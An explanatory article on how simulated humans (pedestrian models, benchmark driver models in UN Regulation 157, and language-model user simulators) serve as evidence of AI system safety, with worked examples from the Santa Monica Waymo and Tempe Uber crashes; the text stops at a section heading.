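# Simulated humans as evidence that an AI system is safe

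## What a simulated human is and how a safety claim comes to rest on one

A simulated human is a computational model that stands in for a person in a test of an AI system. Developers of automated cars use simulated humans as pedestrians, as other drivers, and as a standard of careful driving. Developers of chatbots use them as customers, patients and people in distress, usually by instructing a second language model to play the part. The results are then used to argue that the system is safe with real people because it behaved well with simulated ones.

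One such argument concerns a collision in Santa Monica, California. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone. These preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate what would have happened with a person at the wheel. Even a driver paying full attention would have struck the child, it calculated, at about 14 mph, and it presented the difference as demonstrating its system's safety benefit.

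The 14 mph collision with the child was simulated, while the lower speed comes from a real car on a real street. The benefit is the difference between the two speeds, so it is smaller if attentive drivers brake sooner than the model does and larger if they brake later.

### Counterparts, benchmark drivers and judges

Waymo's attentive driver is a *benchmark driver*, a simulated human whose performance sets the standard that the tested system must match or beat. Similarly, under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, an automated car should do at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, whom the regulation represents with driver models. An error in a benchmark driver moves the pass mark without changing how the tested car behaves. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how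 a model that recognises danger late lets a risky car pass, while one that is too careful pushes manufacturers towards cars so cautious that they are of little use in traffic.

A *counterpart* is a simulated human that the tested system interacts with, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a customer asking for a refund. In driving tests, the simplest counterparts are vehicles that follow a fixed path and cannot react to the tested car. More elaborate ones adjust their speed and change lanes, and a few also model how a driver perceives the scene, so that the simulated driver can be distracted. Errors in how counterparts behave change what the system is tested on. If the surrounding drivers always leave plenty of room, for example, the tested car never has to deal with a driver who leaves too little.

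*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) reports this problem in a pilot. In a traffic simulator, a simulated driver followed another car, which then braked. With a widely used driver model at its default settings, there were no collisions, because the model keeps a very large gap. The paper then varied the settings from timid to aggressive, so that the simulated drivers also followed at the short distances seen on real roads. The paper studies a measure of risk and did not test an automated car, but a developer who kept the default settings would have had a spotless but nearly worthless safety record.

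A *simulated judge* rates an interaction in place of the person who took part. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the simulated user also rates the results. A real user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a name, logo, description and banner. The researchers replayed the request with two AI agents, and the image generator failed for both. One agent drew the logo and banner in code and delivered the files. The other provided text prompts to paste into another image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so anyone scoring the agents by user approval would have rated them equal.

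Judges can also be too generous on some questions and too strict on others. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a customer-service agent and rated it, and the language model GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. The model rated the agent as more human-like and more worth using again than the people did, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

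Errors are harder to repair in some roles than in others. If a simulated human is a bad benchmark or judge, the record of what the system did is still sound, and someone can compare it with a better driver model or have people read the transcripts. A bad counterpart makes the record itself unsound, because the system was responding to behaviour that no real person would have shown, so the only remedy is to run the test again.

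### The inference and its weak point

Written out, the argument from simulated humans to safety has three lines:

1. The system did well with the simulated humans.
2. The simulated humans resemble real people in the respects that affect the outcome.
3. So the system will do well with real people.

The argument has the same structure for a benchmark driver: the car outperformed the model, the model drives as well as a careful person, so the car outperforms a careful person.

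Running the test establishes line 1, and running it more often makes line 1 more certain. Line 2, the claim of resemblance, is about people, so more simulation has no bearing on it. It needs evidence that comes from people at some point, whether through recordings, experiments or actual use. Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat a good score with a simulator as evidence only that the agent copes with that simulator and its particular habits of giving out details, responding to errors and deciding when the job is done.

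A simulated human needs to match real people only in the respects that affect the outcome. A simulated airline customer who writes longer sentences than real customers do may be harmless if the agent rebooks the flight either way. One who gives name, email address and order number in the first message makes the agent's job easier, because the agent doesn't have to ask for them. Which differences matter depends on the system under test, and developers often can't tell beforehand. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the language model that played the user, and the agent's success rate moved by nearly nine percentage points, so the rates can't all be accurate for the same real customers.

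A small invented example shows how far a failure of resemblance can carry. Suppose a simulator plays only cooperative users, and the system fails 1% of them. Among the real users, 90% are cooperative and also meet a failure 1% of the time, but 10% are impatient, and the system fails 20% of those. The true failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

The failure rate among real users, 2.9%, is almost three times the test result. With 1,000 simulated conversations, the developer's estimate will usually land between 0.4% and 1.6%. With a million, it will usually land between 0.98% and 1.02%, but that is still about 1.9 percentage points too low. The error equals the share of impatient users multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates (0.1 × 19 points), so running more simulations doesn't reduce it. Out of every 1,000 real users, 29 would meet a failure, and 20 of those would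 be impatient users, the group that the test left out.

Adding impatient simulated users helps, but the developer then has to know how common impatient people are among real users. If half the simulated users were impatient, the failure rate would be 10.5%; if 2% were, it would be about 1.4%. The developer can learn the true share only by observing real users, although a fairly small human sample may be enough to correct a large simulated one statistically. The 20% failure rate with impatient simulated users also needs support, since simulated impatience may differ from real impatience.

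Difficult users can plausibly matter this much. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) compared cooperative simulated users with several uncooperative types. Users who kept wandering off topic lowered agents' success the most, by 29.1% on average. Because these users were also simulated, the result shows that agents are sensitive to the user's behaviour, but not how often real people behave that way.

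### Realism and predictive validity

Researchers can assess how closely simulated humans resemble real ones in two ways. *Realism* is how closely the simulated human acts like a person, for instance in the length of its messages or the timing of its braking. *Predictive validity* is how well results with simulated humans predict results with real ones. Researchers have several times found that improving one does not improve the other.

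Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, drew the distinction mathematically. Let M(A, U) be the performance of an agent A with real users U, say the share of conversations in which users reach their goal, and let M(A, U\*) be its performance with simulated users U\*. For evaluating agents, a simulator is good enough when

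|M(A, U) − M(A, U\*)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest error that the evaluator will tolerate. How the simulated users talk does not enter into it. For training an agent, Bernard and Balog argue, the aim is different, and the simulated users should choose their next action as real users would.

They also explain why ranking agents correctly is too weak a test. Suppose two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator estimates 5% and 80%, and another estimates 15% and 25%. Both rank the agents correctly, but the 80% would badly mislead anyone deciding whether the better agent is fit for release. Most safety claims similarly depend on an agent's absolute performance rather than its rank.

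Bernard and Balog ranked simulators by similarity to recorded users and again by error in predicting success. In six of ten comparisons, the simulators that did better on one ranking tended to do worse on the other. The evidence is limited because each ranking held only four simulators, no live users took part, and the success labels came from a formula whose weights Bernard and Balog call somewhat arbitrary. It is enough to show that a more realistic simulator can be worse at predicting success, but not to establish how often this happens.

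Later work with real users had a similar result. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ran six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on things like apps and designs. The simulator from an earlier project, SimulatorArena, best reproduced the reference ranking of nine agents, but it scored lower on resemblance to real users than the researchers' own best simulator, both across the population (79 against 87 out of 100) and within individual sessions (74 against 83). Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, was 0.67 for SimulatorArena and 0.44 for the more lifelike simulator. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so without ties SimulatorArena put 6 pairs in the wrong order and the more lifelike simulator put 10. This result is suggestive at best, because the difference is only four pairs and a language model labelled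 the user reactions behind both rankings.

Attempts to make a simulator more realistic can make its results less accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to make it behave more like the people they had observed. Some features of its behavior moved closer to the human ones, but the *calibration error* (the average gap, across groups of tasks, between success rates with simulated users and with real ones) rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The trial covered 50 tasks, and the researchers don't take it as proof that better instructions can't work.

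In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2023) call the ability to predict performance with real users the ultimate measure of a simulator. That seems right for safety evidence, but a developer can measure predictive validity only for systems that real people have already used, and safety tests are usually for systems that they haven't. The developer therefore needs some reason to expect a simulator that predicted well for earlier systems to do so for a new one. The most obvious candidate is realism in the behaviours that drive the outcome.

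### Valid for what?

*Validity* is how well a test result supports the claim drawn from it, so the same simulated human can be valid for one claim but not for another. Regulators of medical products use the term *context of use* for the specification this requires. For AI testing, it means the specific question, system and population for which a developer offers a simulation as evidence. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation of guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, Pathmanathan (2024) advises manufacturers to begin with a question about the real world, and to avoid one as broad as whether the device is safe. He gives the example of whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst load it is likely to meet.

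The *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which took effect in the European Union in July 2026, adds that the developer should describe the data behind the model and any other evidence that bears on the question. A model that supplies the only evidence for a decision has high influence on it, and the more serious a wrong decision would be, the more thorough the evaluation has to be. Both documents belong to a wider practice of credibility assessment, the structured review of whether a simulation can be trusted for its stated purpose. Neither was written for chatbot users, and the American guidance excludes standalone data-driven models, which include a language model playing a patient. Still, the habit of stating the question first carries over easily. A driver model might answer how fast an attentive driver would have hit a particular child,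 but establishing whether driverless cars are safer than people takes much more evidence.

The 14 mph figure comes from *counterfactual simulation*, which replays a recorded event with one participant's behaviour replaced by a model's. The analyst keeps the road, the parked vehicle and the child's path, replaces the automated car's braking with the model driver's, and computes what follows. Waymo has also used the method to replace a human driver with software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) examines occasions on which a human operator took control of a test car, and simulates what the software would have done if the operator had not. The paper argues that such replays are more realistic than invented scenes, because everything up to the takeover really happened and the computation covers only the next few seconds. It also acknowledges that models of human behaviour were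 still a work in progress.

The driver model matters in those few seconds. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (Bärgman, Boda and Dozza, 2017) replayed crashes from a large American study of everyday driving to estimate how much a safety system would have helped, and the estimate depended heavily on the choice of driver model. No one can check such an estimate against what would have happened, because real driving yields one outcome per episode. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out this limit and had to build its test cases in a driving simulator, where the same scene can run again with a different action. For a real collision, the best available check is an indirect one, which is to test the driver model on other events in which a person was driving.

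### Why developers simulate people at all

Testers often cannot avoid these difficulties by using real people instead. No one is allowed to send children into the road to see whether a car stops, and large-scale trials of an unproven car put everyone else in traffic at risk.

Rare events are also hard to measure in real traffic. Wang and colleagues cite a calculation from German accident statistics that an automated car would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the 5% significance level, that it is about twice as good as human drivers at avoiding fatal accidents. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about 150 years. Road planners have a milder version of this problem. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) notes that reliable crash data often take several years to collect, and that field observation can only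 assess changes that have already been built.

For chatbots, the more ordinary reasons to simulate people are cost and repeatability. Recruiting people to test every new version of an agent is expensive, and the same person can't come to a problem fresh twice. A simulated customer can make the same request of two versions, which makes it far easier to tell whether a change to the software caused a difference in the results.

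The reason for simulating people affects how easily developers can check that the simulation resembles real users. Developers who simulate to save money can still pay for a smaller study with real users and compare the results. But if they simulate because the real test would be dangerous or the event is rare, the human data that could confirm the resemblance are scarce for the same reason.

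## Simulated pedestrians in virtual tests of automated cars

Developers test how an automated car behaves around pedestrians by having its software drive through a virtual town with simulated ones. Much of the research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that has a built-in pedestrian.

### Scripted walkers

The simplest simulated pedestrian sets off when the car comes within a set distance or time, then follows a fixed path at a fixed speed regardless of what the car does. The CARLA simulator has a slightly more elaborate pedestrian. The tester gives it a destination and a maximum speed, and the simulator moves it along a walkable route with simple avoidance of whatever is nearby. This pedestrian doesn't predict where a car is going or decide whether there is time to cross.

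In March 2018, an automated Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's setup switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Volvo then used a scripted pedestrian to simulate what that braking would have done. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle, but she always walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

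In those 17 cases, the braking worked by giving her time to walk clear. If she had stopped or stepped back, as pedestrians in danger sometimes do, the count might have been different. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard Volvo either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. The track test checks the simulated brakes and sensors against real ones, but it doesn't check the simulated pedestrian, because the dummy doesn't react to the car either.

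Other scripts are written to cause trouble for the car. One "adversarial jaywalker" can dash out, freeze in mid-road or retreat, and researchers have also built pedestrians designed to steer into the car. Such pedestrians can expose a fault in the car's software, but they don't show how often real people would trigger it.

### Social force models

Social force models came from the study of crowds. In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed treating walkers as if pushes and pulls acted on them, although the "forces" really stand for motivation. In simplified notation, the equation is

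d**w**/dt = (v⁰**e** − **v**)/τ + **F**(people) + **F**(borders) + **F**(attractions) + random fluctuations.

Here **w** is the walker's preferred velocity at that moment, and **v** is the actual velocity, which the model caps at a maximum speed. The first term pulls the walker back towards a desired speed v⁰ in the direction **e** of the destination, over a time τ of half a second. The next two terms push the walker away from other people and from walls. The attraction term draws the walker towards friends or shop windows, and the last term adds random variation. Helbing and Molnár left the attraction and random terms out of their simulations.

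With their settings, a wall repels a walker with an acceleration of about 4 m/s² at half a metre, 0.3 m/s² at one metre and almost none at two. Those distances suit a corridor, but a car at 30 km/h covers two metres in about a quarter of a second, so a pedestrian who responded to it as to a moving wall would react far too late. Traffic models therefore need a separate force for vehicles.

The simulated walkers formed lanes on a busy walkway and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do, but the simulations included no vehicles. Later validations of crowd simulators have often left out vehicles too. Dridi (2014), in *Pedestrian Flow Simulation Validation and Verification Techniques*, compared one simulator's crowd densities and walking speeds with observations of pilgrims in Mecca. Agreement on these measures is useful for designing exits, but it is weak evidence that a simulator can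 predict whether a person will step in front of a car.

Models that simulate only movement can fail even in crowds. *Agent-based simulation of collective cooperation* describes an experiment in which everyone who tried to walk through a dense waiting crowd succeeded by interacting with the people in it, whereas simulators often fail at this. Crossing a road also takes more than movement, because the pedestrian has to decide whether to go or wait. A movement model can use a force to bend a pedestrian's path around a car, but its equation doesn't represent that decision.

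### Layered decision models

*A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior* (Larter, Queiroz and colleagues, 2022) adds a decision layer to a social force model. At each step of the simulation, a behaviour tree (a branching set of conditions and actions) picks a manoeuvre, such as waiting at the crosswalk or entering it. A middle layer turns the manoeuvre into a target point and a speed, and the social force model, which includes a vehicle term, computes the movement. Testers can also set how aggressive the pedestrian is, from one that waits for a green light to one that crosses on red if no vehicle puts it in danger.

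The researchers checked the model against drone recordings from two sites in Ontario, replacing one real pedestrian at a time with a simulated one. At a busy intersection, the simulated pedestrians chose the same crosswalk as the real ones in all 253 cases. They also made the same choice to go or wait at a yellow or red light in 145 of 148 cases. At a crosswalk without signals, their positions differed from those of the real pedestrians by an average of 1.36 metres.

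These figures overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers gave each simulated pedestrian the real one's destination and average speed, then searched by hand for the settings that best fitted that person. The model can evidently reproduce behaviour that is already known, which is much easier than predicting what a new pedestrian will do. The cars also followed their recorded paths, so no driver could respond to the simulated pedestrian. Larter and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out communication with drivers, age differences, and errors of perception and judgement.

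### Cognitive models of the decision to cross

A pedestrian accepts a gap in traffic by crossing before the next car arrives. The car's *time to arrival* is how long it will take to reach the crossing point. Simple statistical models give a probability of crossing that rises with time to arrival. More detailed models simulate how the pedestrian decides. In these models, the pedestrian sees the car imperfectly, builds up evidence in favour of crossing, and sets off once that evidence passes a threshold.

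*Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines several such mechanisms in a model known as COMMOTIONS. The simulated pedestrian estimates the car's position and speed from noisy vision, judges whether the driver is likely to yield, and weighs going first against going second. The model needs no special rule to make the pedestrian hesitate. The pedestrian is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the time available, but overestimating it can be fatal, while underestimating it means only a short wait, so an uncertain pedestrian tends to slow down.

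Markkula and colleagues compared the model with people in virtual reality. In 7,200 trials, 60 participants decided whether and when to cross in front of approaching cars. When a car was yielding, some crossed early and others waited until it had nearly stopped. Only the versions of the model with both a statistical correction for noisy vision and a gradual build-up of evidence reproduced this split. The researchers used these results to choose among versions, so a second experiment is the better test. In its 1,280 encounters, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators. The model predicted well how timing and whether there was a zebra crossing affected who went first, although the researchers hadn't fitted it to those encounters.

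This is unusually good evidence for a simulated pedestrian, but it covers only one driver meeting one pedestrian. The model's drivers were also less likely than real ones to speed up and claim priority, and some versions of the model tended to get stuck at a standstill. The participants may also have been bolder than they would be on a street, because no car can hurt anyone in virtual reality.

### Replacing CARLA's pedestrian

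*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, January 2026) describes tests of the COMMOTIONS pedestrian in CARLA. Markkula is an author of both papers. In each run, an automated car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h with no other traffic, and a pedestrian appeared two metres back from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The researchers tested COMMOTIONS and CARLA's own pedestrian with two driving systems: CARLA's simple one and Autoware, an open-source system with full perception and planning. They ran each combination 20 times at each timing. Each set of 20 COMMOTIONS runs used five simulated individuals, with four runs each.

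The COMMOTIONS pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and nearly 100% at 18 seconds, and studies of people have found a similar rise. CARLA's pedestrian showed no clear trend. With CARLA's car, it often crossed first even at 6 seconds, and the car braked suddenly (at more than 2.5 m/s²) in over 80% of those 6-second runs. With the COMMOTIONS pedestrian, sudden braking occurred in less than 20% of runs at every timing, and almost never when Autoware was driving. CARLA's pedestrian was in several collisions, mostly at 10 and 14 seconds, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrian was in none.

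Because the driving systems were the same throughout, a developer could have reported either that the car hit pedestrians or that it didn't, depending on which pedestrian model the simulator used. COMMOTIONS is probably more realistic, but the comparison with people relies on the rising trend rather than exact rates, because these pedestrians started further back than the participants in most experiments. 160 runs without a collision also don't establish much about safety, since even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a collision rate of almost 2%.

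The researchers then drew 100 simulated individuals from COMMOTIONS and searched for the timing that gave each one the narrowest margin in front of CARLA's car. They measured the margin as the time between one party and the other passing the conflict point, and counted anything under 1.5 seconds as unsafe. Only eight individuals ever fell below that, mostly when the car started 6 to 10 seconds away, and only in some runs. If 8% of pedestrians are like these eight, a test with five random individuals has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them.

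Finally, the researchers tuned the distance at which CARLA's car starts an emergency stop. They tuned it separately against the risky COMMOTIONS encounters, random COMMOTIONS encounters and the adversarial jaywalker, then tested every version on the same 100 COMMOTIONS encounters.

| Car tuned against | Average margin | Smallest margin | Encounters with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
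| Nothing (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky COMMOTIONS encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Adversarial jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning against the jaywalker made the car stop too early and lose twice as much time as before. Tuning against the risky encounters kept every margin above 1.5 seconds, partly because the final test included those same encounters. The researchers didn't test any of the tuned cars with real people.

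### Why ignoring the car and always yielding can both mislead

A simulated pedestrian who ignores the car can make a test harder or easier than one who responds to it. Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide and a pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s, so crossing takes about 2.9 seconds. If the car is 2 seconds away, a pedestrian who ignores it walks into its path when most people would have waited, so the test exaggerates the danger. If the car is 4 seconds away, the same pedestrian leaves the lane about a second before it arrives, and the car doesn't need to react. A real person might hesitate halfway across, and the test misses that danger.

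A simulated pedestrian who always yields has the opposite faults. If the car is 2 seconds away, the pedestrian stays on the kerb, so even a car that couldn't detect pedestrians would pass the test. If the car is 4 seconds away, the pedestrian may start to cross and then stop in the lane as the car approaches, creating an emergency that most people would avoid by walking on.

CARLA's results are wrong in both directions. Compared with COMMOTIONS, CARLA's pedestrian left much smaller average margins when the car started close and much larger ones when it started far away, so a developer can't assume that results with such a pedestrian are at least conservative.

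### A pedestrian trained by trial and error

Wang, Ebel and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian to cross the road by trial and error in the CARLA driving simulator (*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, September 2026). The pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, misjudges their distance, and decides every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a car hits it, with smaller adjustments for time, effort, progress and near misses.

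The researchers checked whether the model showed ten behaviours found in studies of real pedestrians. For four of them, they could compare its results with data from a controlled experiment with people. These were the effects of a car's time to arrival and speed on gap acceptance, and the effects of its speed and stopping distance on how soon people start crossing when it yields. The model reproduced the human patterns but not the exact timings, and the researchers attributed the mismatch partly to different starting positions.

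They had no comparable human figures for the other six behaviours, which include hesitating, growing impatient, turning back and crossing lane by lane, so they checked only that each behaviour changed in the direction that published studies describe. This test is weak because a simulated pedestrian that hesitates more in heavy traffic would pass it even if it hesitated twice as often as people do, or half as often.

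The collision rate gives more reason for doubt. Cars hit the new pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% of 2,000 for CARLA's own. The researchers call this much closer to human data and acknowledge that it exceeds real rates, but it is still far too high to be realistic. At that rate, someone who crossed two roads a day would be hit about once a week. This may be partly because the researchers trained the pedestrian among drivers who didn't yield to it. The reward points may also contribute. Counting only the two main rewards, a crossing with a one-in-four chance of a collision breaks even (0.75 × 40 = 0.25 × 120), and real people presumably want far better odds.

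Neither this study nor the one with COMMOTIONS tested the same automated car with both real and simulated pedestrians and compared the outcomes, which would directly test predictive validity. Virtual reality could make such a test safe. *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (2023) describes a system that uses virtual reality and motion capture to let people encounter simulated automated cars in CARLA. The paper gives usability examples and a first measure of how present people felt in the virtual street.

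### Agents learned from recorded traffic

Developers can also train simulated road users to imitate recordings of real traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) explains why replaying the recordings unchanged isn't enough. Once the tested car departs from what the recorded car did, the replayed road users can't adapt, so they appear much more aggressive than people are. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules, by contrast, accommodate the car too readily. Waymo set up the challenge to encourage the development of simulated road users that behave between these two extremes.

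Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulate the next 8 seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The organisers then compare the simulations with what really happened on nine measures, covering speed and acceleration, distances and collisions, and position relative to the road edge. For each measure, they turn the 32 simulations into a histogram and look up how probable it makes the recorded behaviour. The score for a scene is

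M = Σ wⱼmⱼ,

where mⱼ is the likelihood on measure j, averaged over time, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Collisions and leaving the road count double, so each makes up about 18% of the score. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) calls the result a measure of human-likeness and contrasts it with the threshold-based safety checks in another driving benchmark.

In 2023, simulated road users that moved at random scored 0.155, and those that kept a constant velocity scored 0.287. The best entry scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recording scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum.

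A simulator can score highly even if its pedestrians never do anything dangerous. Suppose someone dashes into the road in one of every 1,000 scenes, and a simulator whose pedestrians never do this scores zero on those scenes and 0.645 on the rest. Its overall score falls by less than 0.001, while the top two entries in 2023 were 0.009 apart. The loss is small because the final score averages likelihoods across scenes. If it averaged their logarithms instead, a simulator that treated something that happened as nearly impossible would score much lower.

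The challenge also gave entrants a reason to remove dangerous events from their simulations, because its recordings contain few collisions or close calls. Several teams designed their methods to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers, and that a bad automated car should sometimes crash in simulation. One entry discarded simulated futures that contained collisions, which could remove crashes that the tested car caused and make it look safer than it was.

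In the 2023 edition, no one could enter a scene after the simulation began. This ruled out a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle, as the child in Santa Monica did. Montali and colleagues planned to reward realistic entrances in a later edition.

### Pedestrians outside crosswalks

In the Tempe crash, the design that failed to account for pedestrian behaviour was the Uber car's driving software, not a simulator. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and the NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and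 an unknown object, and it disregarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had the information it needed to anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way, and Uber trained operators for such encounters. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

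Simulated pedestrians who cross only at crosswalks could not have exposed this omission. Wang, Dogar and colleagues used a single zebra crossing, and Wang, Ebel and colleagues list jaywalking among the situations their pedestrian model doesn't yet cover.

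## The model drivers written into UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, and the humans it simulates are benchmark drivers. The version in force since January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. Such a system keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver, who must take over when the system signals. It may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

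### Preventable and unpreventable collisions

The regulation forbids the automated car from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives guidance on which collisions count as preventable in three situations: another car cuts in, the car in front leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car in front brakes hard. An engineer simulates the situation with a model driver in place of the automated system. If the model driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it too. Otherwise, the automated car is only expected to make the collision less severe.

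The annex offers two model drivers, "Performance model 1" (called the reaction-time model here) and the Fuzzy Safety Model. It has no rule for cases in which they give different results.

### The reaction-time model

In a cut-in, the reaction-time model allows the other car to wander up to 0.375 m either side of the centre of its own lane. Once the car goes further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration then rises steadily to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The model can't steer, and it takes the same time to react whether the other car drifts across or swerves.

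Suppose the other car is 20 m ahead when it leaves its wandering zone, and the gap is closing at 10 m/s.

| Stage | Duration | Gap at the end | Closing speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk and reacting | 1.15 s | 8.5 m | 10 m/s |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 2.96 m | 7.7 m/s |
| Full braking | 0.5 s | 0 m | 3.8 m/s |

At full braking, the model needs 3.93 m to lose the remaining 7.7 m/s of closing speed, but it has only 2.96 m. It hits the other car at about 3.8 m/s, so the collision counts as unpreventable. If the model reacted 0.1 seconds sooner, it would have an extra metre and would stop closing with about 3 cm to spare. The collision would then count as preventable, and an automated car that failed to avoid it would be at fault.

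The example leaves out that the regulation lets the model brake slightly harder, at 0.85 g, once the other car is fully in front. Even if the model braked that hard from the start, it would still crash, at about 2.5 m/s.

The regulation also has a separate, binding rule for cut-ins, which doesn't involve a model driver. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time to collision is greater than

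v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, where v is the closing speed. The rule applies if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. In the example, the time to collision falls to that level about 0.8 seconds after the other car leaves its zone. If the car is already 0.3 m over the marking by then, the binding rule requires the automated car to avoid a collision that the reaction-time model would excuse. In a slower cut-in, the tyre gets there later, and this rule no longer applies.

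### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The reaction-time model either does nothing or brakes as hard as it can. Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) that careful drivers also slow down gently when they see trouble coming. They proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model to represent this. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly safe, with a value between 0 and 1.

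The model first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower, and moving sideways on a course that would bring the two cars together. If so, it compares the gap with two distances:

d(safe) = uτ + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

d(unsafe) = uτ + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

Here u is the model's own speed, w is the other car's speed, and τ is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The question behind both formulas is whether the model could stop in time if the other car braked to a halt at 7 m/s². Beyond the safe distance, it could do so with comfortable braking of 4 m/s². Below the unsafe distance, even its maximum of 6 m/s² would not be enough. Between them, a score called PFS rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks. (The model subtracts a further 2 m from the gap before making the comparison.) A second score, CFS, rises in the same way but assumes that the other car keeps its speed, so it responds only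 to more immediate danger. The braking is then

4 × PFS if CFS is 0, and 4 + 2 × CFS if it is above 0,

in m/s², after the reaction time.

In the example with the 20 m gap, suppose the Fuzzy Safety Model detects no risk until the other car leaves its wandering zone. It starts to brake 0.75 seconds later, with 12.5 m left, and needs about 10.6 m of that gap to slow to the other car's speed under maximum braking. It avoids the crash, despite braking less hard than the reaction-time model, because it doesn't include a 0.4-second delay for perceiving the risk. The collision is therefore preventable under the Fuzzy Safety Model but not under the reaction-time model, though both are in the same annex.

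The same formulas can make the Fuzzy Safety Model brake very early. Suppose the model is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car 50 m ahead in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s. If the cars are each 4.5 m long and 1.5 m apart sideways, any drift towards the model's lane faster than 0.25 m/s sets off the sideways check. The unsafe distance is about 69 m, so the model brakes at 4 m/s², even though the cars are 5 seconds from a collision and the other driver may only be wandering within the lane. The reaction-time model would not brake with 5 seconds to go.

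### Tests in ordinary traffic

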